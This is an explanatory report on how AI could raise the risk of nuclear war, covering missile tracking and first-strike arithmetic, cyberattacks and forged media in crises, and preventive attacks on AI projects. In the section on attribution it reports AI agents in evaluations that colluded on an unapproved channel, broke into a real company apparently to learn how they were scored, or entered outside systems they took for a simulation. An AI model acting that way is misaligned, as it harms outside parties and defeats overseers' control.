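People also disagree about whether a first strike is pointless if any of the enemy's nuclear weapons would survive it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic theorists see no point in a strike without near-certain success, since even 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long favored damage limitation instead, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A government that takes this second view could find a 95% effective tool useful in a crisis, and its rival has to plan for that possibility.

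### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Missile defence relaxes the requirement because it can stop some of the survivors. If each launcher holds one missile with one warhead, and the defence stops each surviving missile with probability *d*, then

chance that nothing gets through = (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))^*n*

With *p* and *d* both at 0.9, this is 37%, compared with 0.003% without a defence, so two mediocre systems together can be as effective as one excellent system.

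The current American defence is far from that level against a large power. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. Against ten single-warhead missiles, the United States could fire four at each and would have about a 66% chance of stopping them all. If each missile carried four warheads, the United States would have about one interceptor per warhead and practically no chance of stopping all 40. Decoys would have a similar effect, and interceptors that share a flaw in recognising them would fail together.

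Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned national missile defence, would add interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile in its first minutes of flight, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But the interceptors circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to help. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Pimpale envisages about 100,000. If each missile required 1,600, that would be enough to stop about 60 launched together from one area, and fewer if they burned faster. Such a system might stop the missiles that survived a good first strike, but not several hundred that Russia launched on warning.

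The cost of missile defence is still discouraging. Winter-Levy said in November 2025 that the United States was discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, partly to get around missile defences.

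### Would a large AI lead be enough?

In 2017 the research institute RAND held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that one group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state find and target its enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, disagreed because most learning systems are inherently open to deception.

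Winter-Levy and Lalwani took a similar view in a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*. They told 80,000 Hours that they think AI will improve tracking but is unlikely to end mutual deterrence soon, because an attacker must overcome submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command systems all at once, while the defender needs to keep only a few weapons safe. Many of the defender's options are also cheap, such as putting netting over a road, which doesn't require an advanced AI industry.

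Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach because the equipment costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. AI that automated most engineering could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and the leading country might then build satellites, missiles and interceptors faster than its rival could respond. Pimpale estimates that the buildup would take two to five years once the lead was large enough.

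Pimpale's figures only partly support a tenfold cut. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending, and production makes up the rest, 31 to 51%. If AI made all research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect production savings, such as satellite parts that sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. In another of Pimpale's examples, AI lowers the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold cut, and a tenfold cut would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile.

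Even so, the argument identifies a real weakness in the sceptical case, which depends on the defender having time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept this. They expect periods of danger if AI improves one side's capabilities faster than the other side adapts, and they note that a rival might not notice better analysis of existing data but would notice thousands of new satellites. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the outcome depends on the target. It argues that China's own AI industry will probably let it keep up, that Russia is more vulnerable in the long run, and that the smaller nuclear powers would be easiest to disarm.

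The arithmetic supports that order, at least for the smaller powers. A disarming strike on Russia within the next decade looks very unlikely on the public evidence. A disarming strike on a state with a few dozen weapons is more plausible, and AI could make it more feasible without a revolution in manufacturing.

### What a threatened country can do

**Decoys and disguise.** If a country with 100 launchers adds nine convincing decoys for each, an attacker who can't tell them apart has to hit 1,000 targets instead of 100. AI can also help a country hide its weapons. Fetter and Sankaran suggest using generative AI to produce fake radio traffic, with hundreds of cheap transmitters for each real one. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes that Geist calls AI a potential "fog of war machine" for this reason.

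**Dispersal.** Launchers can move at night, hide in tunnels and drive faster. This makes them harder to hit but raises the risk of accidents.

A country can jam radar satellites or shoot them down to open gaps in coverage. Participants in RAND's third workshop thought it would be better to attack the sensors and communications than the AI itself. But satellites often serve several purposes, so attacking them carries the same risk of inadvertent escalation as attacking other shared equipment.

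A country can offset better tracking by building a larger arsenal. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, going from 100 launchers to 300 cuts the chance that none survives from 37% to 5%. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns that this logic drives arms races. The rival then has more weapons to worry about and more reason to improve its own tracking.

**Launch on warning** is probably the cheapest and most dangerous response for a country that doubts its missiles would survive an attack. Geist and Lohn think Russia had already moved in this direction by 2018. It had planned to rely on mobile missiles, but worries about American tracking seem to have led it to invest again in large silo-based missiles, which it would have to launch during an attack or risk losing.

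An attacker could also try to disable the command network, for instance by hacking it. A country that fears this may give junior officers authority to launch, which protects its ability to retaliate but raises the risk of unauthorised use.

### Fear without the capability

Most of these responses depend on what a government believes its rival can do. Geist and Lohn conclude that a tracking system only needs to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. The owner of a system that nearly works might be tempted to gamble, and the other side still has enough weapons to fire first.

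A government can't easily check whether a rival's AI can find its missiles. In 2018 Reuters reported a secret Pentagon programme that used AI to look for signs of missile launches in North Korea and elsewhere. Russia and China may reasonably fear that software built to find a few North Korean launchers will later find theirs. American officials could deny this, but they could not prove their denial without revealing what the software can do, which would help other countries hide their launchers.

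The earlier example of a leader who launches only if he is at least 90% sure shows how such a fear could lead to war. Under moderate tension he waited, because an alarm was only 50% likely to be real. If he came to believe that AI had exposed his hidden forces, he might lower his threshold to 40%, and would then launch on the same alarm. His belief alone could cause this, even if the warning system and the number of launchers that would survive an attack had not changed.

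*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise treats beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, as a cause of the nuclear risks that states accept. Predictions that AI will soon make a disarming strike possible could therefore do some harm even if they are wrong. Some states might even consider attacking a rival's AI projects to prevent it from gaining a lead. The predictions could also help if they lead governments to choose decoys and quieter submarines before a crisis leaves only faster and riskier options.

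### When better surveillance reassures

Surveillance can also reduce tension between rivals. Fetter and Sankaran argue that frequent satellite images make it easier to count a rival's weapons, check their status and monitor arms control agreements, so countries have less reason to assume the worst. During a crisis, a picture of launchers still in their garrisons is good evidence that their owner isn't preparing to use them.

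Whether satellite surveillance reassures or threatens depends largely on how recent the images are. Images taken every day or every few hours are enough to count launchers and notice a build-up, but a launcher on the road could move almost anywhere in a large region between them. Updates every few minutes barely improve the count but make the launchers much easier to target. Two governments that wanted the reassurance without the threat could in principle limit the number of radar satellites, which are visible in orbit, but neither could see how well the other's software on the ground uses the images.

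A country's surveillance of its own surroundings is less of a problem. AI that helps Russia or China detect foreign submarines entering a bastion protects their missile submarines and gives their leaders more reason to wait when a warning of attack is doubtful. The United States would lose some of its ability to threaten those submarines, which supporters of damage limitation would see as a disadvantage.

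## Cyberattacks and false information in a nuclear crisis

A government can also misjudge a crisis because someone has broken into its computers or fed it convincing lies, and AI could make both more common. An intrusion into a network that serves nuclear forces may look like the first stage of an attack, even if the intruder only meant to spy. Fabricated video, audio or documents could convince leaders, or a public that pressures them, of something that never happened. Shaw and colleagues warn that leaving the launch decision to a human may not be enough if the information behind it is unreliable.

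### How an intrusion could lead to escalation

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its enemy was launching a cyberattack on its nuclear forces.

- **Spying looks like an attack.** Nuclear rivals want to know whether the other side is preparing to launch, and may break into its networks to find out. Working out what a piece of malicious software does takes time. Even if it can only copy files, the weakness that let it in could later let in something worse.
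- **Malicious software spreads.** A state attacks a network that supports conventional forces, and the software moves on to one that supports nuclear forces.
- **The wrong country gets the blame.** China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks. If the United States found a Chinese intrusion during a confrontation with Russia, it might assume that Russia was responsible.

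Most cyberattacks require an earlier break-in, and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that the network's operator often can't tell whether such a break-in is meant to prepare an attack or to spy. A state that waits for proof that an attack is planned may therefore have to wait until it begins.

Equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces makes all three mistakes more likely. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) considers such sharing arguably more worrying than the use of AI inside nuclear command systems. Shared equipment can be dangerous even for a country confident that its submarines would survive. Acton writes that if the United States wrongly concluded that Russia was disabling American early warning satellites, it might expect a nuclear attack to follow. American policy at the time explicitly kept open the option of a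 nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

Disabling a nuclear command network would be very hard. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses how hard it is to get into one remotely and control it without being noticed. AI may make this easier, but no public evidence shows by how much. But a false alarm can happen without a successful attack. Acton points out that a state that doubts it could detect a sophisticated intrusion might suspect one whenever an ageing component fails.

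### Working out who did it, and whether anyone ordered it

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel.

AI agents could also launch cyberattacks on targets that no person chose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluators scored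 them. An outside observer could easily mistake hundreds of coordinated intruders for a government operation.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it.

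Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that officials and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. The outages still looked suspicious because of their timing and the organisations affected, and they drew attention to AI. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on software patching, which many organisations had sped up because AI was finding so many flaws.

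None of these events involved nuclear systems, and they provide little evidence about whether an AI agent could enter one. They do show how misleading the first few minutes can be. METR's account of the July attack, published on 26 August, drew on evidence about the agents' reasoning. A rival government would have had neither that evidence nor the time. If it had traced the attack to OpenAI's computers, it still would not have learned whether anyone in Washington had approved it.

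American and Chinese experts put similar scenarios to their governments in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control, and then interferes with a nuclear command network. The country under attack could have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. In another, one country's defensive AI automatically responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened.

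More frequent intrusions might not make each one more dangerous. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 crises, the rival is preparing a nuclear strike in 10. Security staff discover an intrusion in 5 of those 10, and in 50 of the other 990, where the cause is spying, a third party or a stray agent. The rival is therefore preparing a strike in about 9% of the crises where an intrusion is discovered. If AI makes intrusions from the other causes four times as common, the figure falls to 2.4%, and a leader who knows this should worry less about each discovery. But the number of discoveries rises from 55 to 205. A leader who reacts to each one as before has almost four times as many chances to make a terrible mistake, and a rival that is planning a strike can hide more easily among the harmless intrusions.

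### What players did with a cyberweapon

Much of the writing on this subject assumes that a government would panic if it found its nuclear command system vulnerable. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested that assumption in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose nuclear-armed neighbour was stirring up a revolt in one of its regions. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyberattack that would probably disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether the enemy had one that would probably disable the team's.

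| Who could disable the other's command system | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the enemy | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

Only nine of the 97 teams that played the second scenario used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21% and 11% could be chance. All nine had a cyberweapon, which is less likely to be chance. If about half of the 97 teams had one, the odds of this are roughly 1 in 500. Vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious, some because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work.

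The main danger in the game was therefore that the side with the better tool would become overconfident. An AI system that found a flaw in a rival's command network could give a state the same confidence, even if the flaw was less useful than it seemed.

Vulnerability led some teams to protect their ability to retaliate by automating it or by giving launch authority to junior commanders. One team told its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, hackers from a third country could have started a nuclear war.

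The game did not test mistaken attribution, because players knew who had access to their network and what that access could do. A real government might discover an intrusion it cannot explain. Other research also gives some reason for calm. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) reviews studies of past cyber operations, wargames and surveys, and reports that they find little sign of cyberattacks making crises more violent. But those operations did not disable a nuclear command system, and most happened before AI agents could carry out long intrusions by themselves.

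### False data and forged messages

Schneider considers attacks that undermine trust in data more dangerous than attacks that disable equipment. Falsifying one sensor's readings would probably achieve little, because other sensors would contradict them. The centres that combine the readings are more attractive targets. Their software is so complex that operators may not understand how it reaches its results, and even a small manipulation could lead them to distrust everything on their screens. They might then ignore accurate data showing that no attack was under way.

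Fabricated media could deceive leaders without any hacking. The clearest nuclear precedents did not involve AI. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later reported, and American diplomats had to establish that the minister had not called. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

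AI can now imitate a particular person's voice cheaply, so a hoaxer no longer needs to be a good mimic. Shaw and colleagues also warn that an adversary could use commercial data to identify the people who run nuclear forces and send each of them tailored messages on private accounts. The hoax call in 2008 went to a president, and only the recipient can check a private call, whereas thousands of strangers may check a fake video on social media within an hour.

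### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is the best test so far of how fabricated media affects fighting between nuclear powers. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged missile and drone attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May.

An altered video from those days showed a Pakistani army spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appearing to admit the loss of two aircraft. The investigative group Bellingcat reported that the video had almost 700,000 views on X before the platform attached a correction, and that several Indian news organisations had treated it as real. Much of the other false material was cruder. People passed off old footage and video game clips as combat, and Indian television channels reported an attack on the port of Karachi that never happened.

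The most dangerous rumour was that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear site at Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. A forged official notice about a leak also circulated. India's air force denied hitting the site, and the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked. If Pakistan's leaders had believed the rumour during the fighting, they might have concluded that India was trying to destroy their nuclear weapons. But they could have asked their own staff at the site, and the rumour spread mostly after the ceasefire.

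The fabrications misled journalists and much of the public, and probably made compromise harder to defend at home. There is no public evidence that they changed a military order or the readiness of either country's nuclear forces. Genuine official statements also caused confusion. On 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that any meeting was scheduled.

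That afternoon, according to India's foreign secretary, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. The officers had an established line between them, so public falsehoods did not prevent them from talking. This was only one four-day conflict, and a forged message on a trusted private channel might have had a very different effect.

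### How to limit the danger

**Isolated and older networks.** The United States used eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear messaging systems until 2019. Few outsiders could reach equipment like that, but spare parts eventually run out. Schneider and colleagues estimate that replacing old American command systems with digital ones would cost more than $77 billion. Disconnecting a network from all others also helps, though Acton doubts that the separation is ever perfect. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these can link nuclear networks to conventional ones.

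**Independent channels.** Schneider's safest option is to duplicate sensors, processing centres and command posts so that no single intrusion can blind or mislead the whole system. This is expensive and makes the system slower and harder to control. Protecting a few central sites is cheaper, but nobody can prove that the protection will hold. She also recommends keeping the ability to work manually. A suspicious message from a foreign leader can similarly be checked by calling back on a separate line that staff have tested beforehand.

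Acton proposes that only a head of government should approve an intrusion into another country's nuclear systems. Sisson similarly proposes that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled attacks on these systems. These rules would restrain governments that follow them, but they wouldn't stop an AI agent from acting without orders. Preventing that depends on how well the agent's developer contains it.

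**Hotlines.** Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the new US–Chinese channel for such incidents to the voluntary measures that made the Cold War rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification.

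Someone also has to answer the hotline. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, Chinese officials refused American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Even if the call is answered, the recipient may doubt that an attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered it would say the same thing. The message would be more convincing if the sender also shut down the system responsible and handed over its records, but it can do that only if it knows which system it was.

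**AI for defenders.** AI can search a country's own code for flaws before an enemy finds them, and defenders have the advantage of full access to that code. But each repair carries some risk, because a faulty patch can take a command system offline. The National Security Agency's outage in November 2026 was inconvenient, but a similar failure in a warning centre during a nuclear crisis could look like the start of an attack. Operators would have to judge whether it is more dangerous to leave a known flaw open for another week or to fix it that day.

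## The race for advanced AI as a cause of war

AI could lead to war before anyone has used it as a weapon, if one country attacks to stop another from getting too far ahead. Most writing on this danger concerns the United States and China. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly everything.

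### Why a state might attack early

In a preventive war, a state fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later. The race for advanced AI could lead a state to reason this way.

1. A government believes that a rival's AI will soon give the rival a decisive military or economic lead.
2. It expects the lead to last.
3. It doesn't trust the rival to hold back once it has the lead.
4. It thinks an attack now could stop the rival at a bearable cost.

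The third step is that the two sides might fail to make a deal, even though war destroys things they both value and some bargain would usually leave both better off. The leading country could promise, for example, to share its technology or never to use it against the other's government. But once dominant, it would have little reason to keep the promise, and the other side would know this in advance. The political scientist James Fearon described this in 1995 as a commitment problem. It can cause a war even if both governments are rational and neither is mistaken about the other's strength.

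Let *p* be the chance that the rival gains the lead, *D* the loss if it does, *s* the chance that an attack prevents this, and *C* the expected cost of attacking. Waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *D*, and attacking has one of *C* + (1 − *s*) × *p* × *D*. Attacking therefore looks better when

*s* × *p* × *D* > *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values everything it has at 100 and thinks a strike on its rival's data centres has a 50% chance of working. It would lose 2 from the strike itself and another 100 if the strike started a nuclear war, which has a 5% chance of happening, so *C* is 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.

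| What the government believes | Expected gain from attacking | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will certainly gain a modest lead (a loss of 10) | 5 | 7 | Wait |
| The rival has a 10% chance of dominance (a loss of 50) | 2.5 | 7 | Wait |
| The rival has a 50% chance of dominance (a loss of 50) | 12.5 | 7 | Attack |
| The same, but the strike has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war | 12.5 | 22 | Wait |

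In the third row, the government accepts a 5% chance of nuclear war because of what it believes about a technology that nobody has built yet. A credible promise could change its mind only by cutting the expected damage from the rival's dominance from 50 to below 28. The example assumes that a successful strike stops the rival for good. A strike that only delayed the rival by a year would be worth much less, unless the attacker could use the year to catch up.

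A country that already has AGI might also attack others to keep its monopoly, as the RAND researcher Karl Mueller notes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. Mueller also thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for the risk of war than how close anyone actually is to AGI.

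### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using this danger as a deterrent. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a country would hold back from trying to build superintelligence on its own because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

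The sabotage would start with covert measures, such as tampering with a model during training, and could escalate to open cyberattacks. Missile strikes on data centres would be a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that some version of this may arise by default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states will threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so they should agree on rules. Governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, set out a ladder of responses, let each other verify what their data centres are doing, and avoid suddenly fortifying them. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works by stopping a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat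 of punishing an attack afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it would give governments some years to negotiate something more stable.

### Would the threat work?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask which of these steps China is supposed to treat as going too far. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors with no human involvement. They add that vague red lines can also deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested the threshold. But a hacker knows when he is shutting down a power grid, while a company that automates 80% of its research, then 90%, then 97%,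 may never notice that it has crossed a line.

Rivals would also have trouble seeing how far each other's AI projects have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its main objection to MAIM. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, which American and British weather aircraft detected by catching radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb. A new AI model leaves no such trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that secrecy makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that verification would help. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't make deterrence work. Until verification is in place, a government that can't see its rival's progress might act too late or bomb an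 ordinary data centre.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work for long, since a country could rebuild its data centres, put them underground or spread its training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. This may be true today, but a credible threat of sabotage would give developers a reason to disperse their hardware.

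Better cybersecurity could also make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. This could happen without any government deciding on it, because companies want to keep thieves and spies out anyway.

The objection to MAIM most relevant to nuclear war is that sabotage could provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that, under the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might have brought a nuclear response, and that a missile strike would probably be worse. China might therefore decide that sabotage was riskier than American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the project stops either way. But this doesn't address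 the fear that the victim will retaliate. For that, they rely mostly on governments coming to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. An American president seems unlikely to see it that way just after Chinese missiles have destroyed several US data centres.

Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues argued in 2025 that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but argue that the threat of sabotage would still force them to spend money on protection and steer them away from the riskiest methods. If so, MAIM might slow a race but not prevent it.

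### Other ways to prevent an attack

Mueller sorts the options into protecting AI projects, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring or rewarding the rival. In the formula above, protection lowers *s*, the threat of retaliation raises *C*, and reassurance lowers *D*. In the third row of the table, halving the strike's chance of success to 25% would cut the expected gain to 6.25, just below the cost, so the government would wait.

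Each option has a weakness. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Threats of retaliation are more believable against a large missile attack than against untraceable sabotage. Reassurance requires trust that the United States and China mostly lack.

Later RAND work favours resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry able to withstand an attack, much as secure nuclear forces can survive a first strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience is close to the opposite of MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain vulnerable. It is probably safer once both sides have it, but the transition could be risky because a rival that sees data centres moving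 underground may conclude that its last chance to strike is passing, as it might if it saw missile launchers leaving their garrisons.

RAND's contributors also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes mainly from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage expects a fast race to make developers cut corners on safety and security.

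*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that would make such an attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI summarized the paper as finding that the race does make war more likely, "if people believe in powerful AI". Other RAND researchers examined six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that AI probably won't cause one.

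### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice before, when a rival was trying to build nuclear weapons.

| Case | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Considered an attack and sounded out Moscow about joint action, then held back | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Hinted at a strike during a border conflict, then held back | The two sides opened talks |
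| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Bombed a reactor | Syria did not retaliate or, as far as is known, rebuild it |
| United States, Israel and Iran, about 2009–10 | Reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to damage centrifuges | Iran replaced them and continued |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, June 2025 | Bombed enrichment sites | The United States was at war with Iran again in 2026 |

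All four attacks in the table hit states that had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union held back from attacking China in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal. An attack on American or Chinese AI projects would be an attack on a nuclear power, so these cases are weak evidence of how the victim would respond. They suggest that a strike often delays a programme without ending it, and Iraq's response suggests that a strike can lead the state to continue the work in secret.

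The comparison also fails in other ways. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from a few specialised plants, while someone can copy a finished AI model to another country in hours. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and ordinary businesses, so destroying them would harm many people outside AI research. By the 1960s, governments knew what a nuclear weapon could do, whereas the military value of AGI is still uncertain. Most countries have agreed by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, but, as Wildeford and Delaney note, governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

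### What governments said and did in 2026

American officials have talked about AI as a race. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The strategy concerned the armed forces' use of AI, not attacks on Chinese laboratories.

In August, after reports that Washington planned to tell its AI partners not to join competing initiatives, China's foreign ministry spokesperson urged all sides to drop the "zero-sum mentality" (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). Each government also accuses the other of hacking its infrastructure. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, describes the American seizure of web domains that officials linked to Chinese state hackers,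 and China's accusation that the United States had prepared to disrupt China's national time service. If governments already expect the other side to plant tools for sabotage, the covert steps of MAIM may be feasible, but each discovery could look like preparation for a more serious attack.

The most explicit discussion of preventive attack came from outside government. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended that American officials use a simulated scenario to work out when and how they might act to keep China from building AGI. Its author, the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, included military strikes on data centres among the options to consider. The Chinese news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reported criticism of the idea as extremely reckless. The think tank also concluded that building AGI would not automatically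 make either country dominant, which weakens the case for such a strike.

Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, during its conflict with the United States. The bombing is evidence that states will treat data centres as targets, but it is not evidence that AI rivalry causes wars, because that war did not start over AI. The United States and China, meanwhile, have kept talking. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, as CNAS notes, and again in Shenzhen in November.

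### If the lead is small or easy to copy

Sceptics think the argument for preventive war fails at its first two steps. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition as a marathon to put AI to use rather than a sprint to invent AGI. The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them often mattered more than inventing them. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and make better use of it. If so, China would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them.

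Copying may already be common. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. If the accusation is correct, an American lead is hard to keep, and China has less reason to fear that lead. But the copying could also give Americans a reason to consider harsher measures.

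Supporters of MAIM reply that a short lead could become a large one if AI takes over AI research. Suppose automation makes one country's research ten times faster, and its rival automates six months later. In those six months, the leader would make as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. Nobody knows whether research could speed up that much, since experiments would still need time and computing power.

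Fearon, who also contributed to the RAND collection, doubts that even a large lead in AI would let a country dominate a nuclear power. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He expects AI to provide neither a near-perfect missile defence nor a reliable disarming strike, though Pimpale thinks AI could make such a strike realistic. If Fearon is right, preventive war is a bad choice, because a nuclear-armed country has less to lose from falling behind in AI and attacking a nuclear-armed leader remains as dangerous as ever.

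Governments may not see it that way. For the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American national security figures and found none who felt confident of predicting AI's effects. Some of the most prominent claims about lasting dominance come from AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Chinese military planners can read that too.

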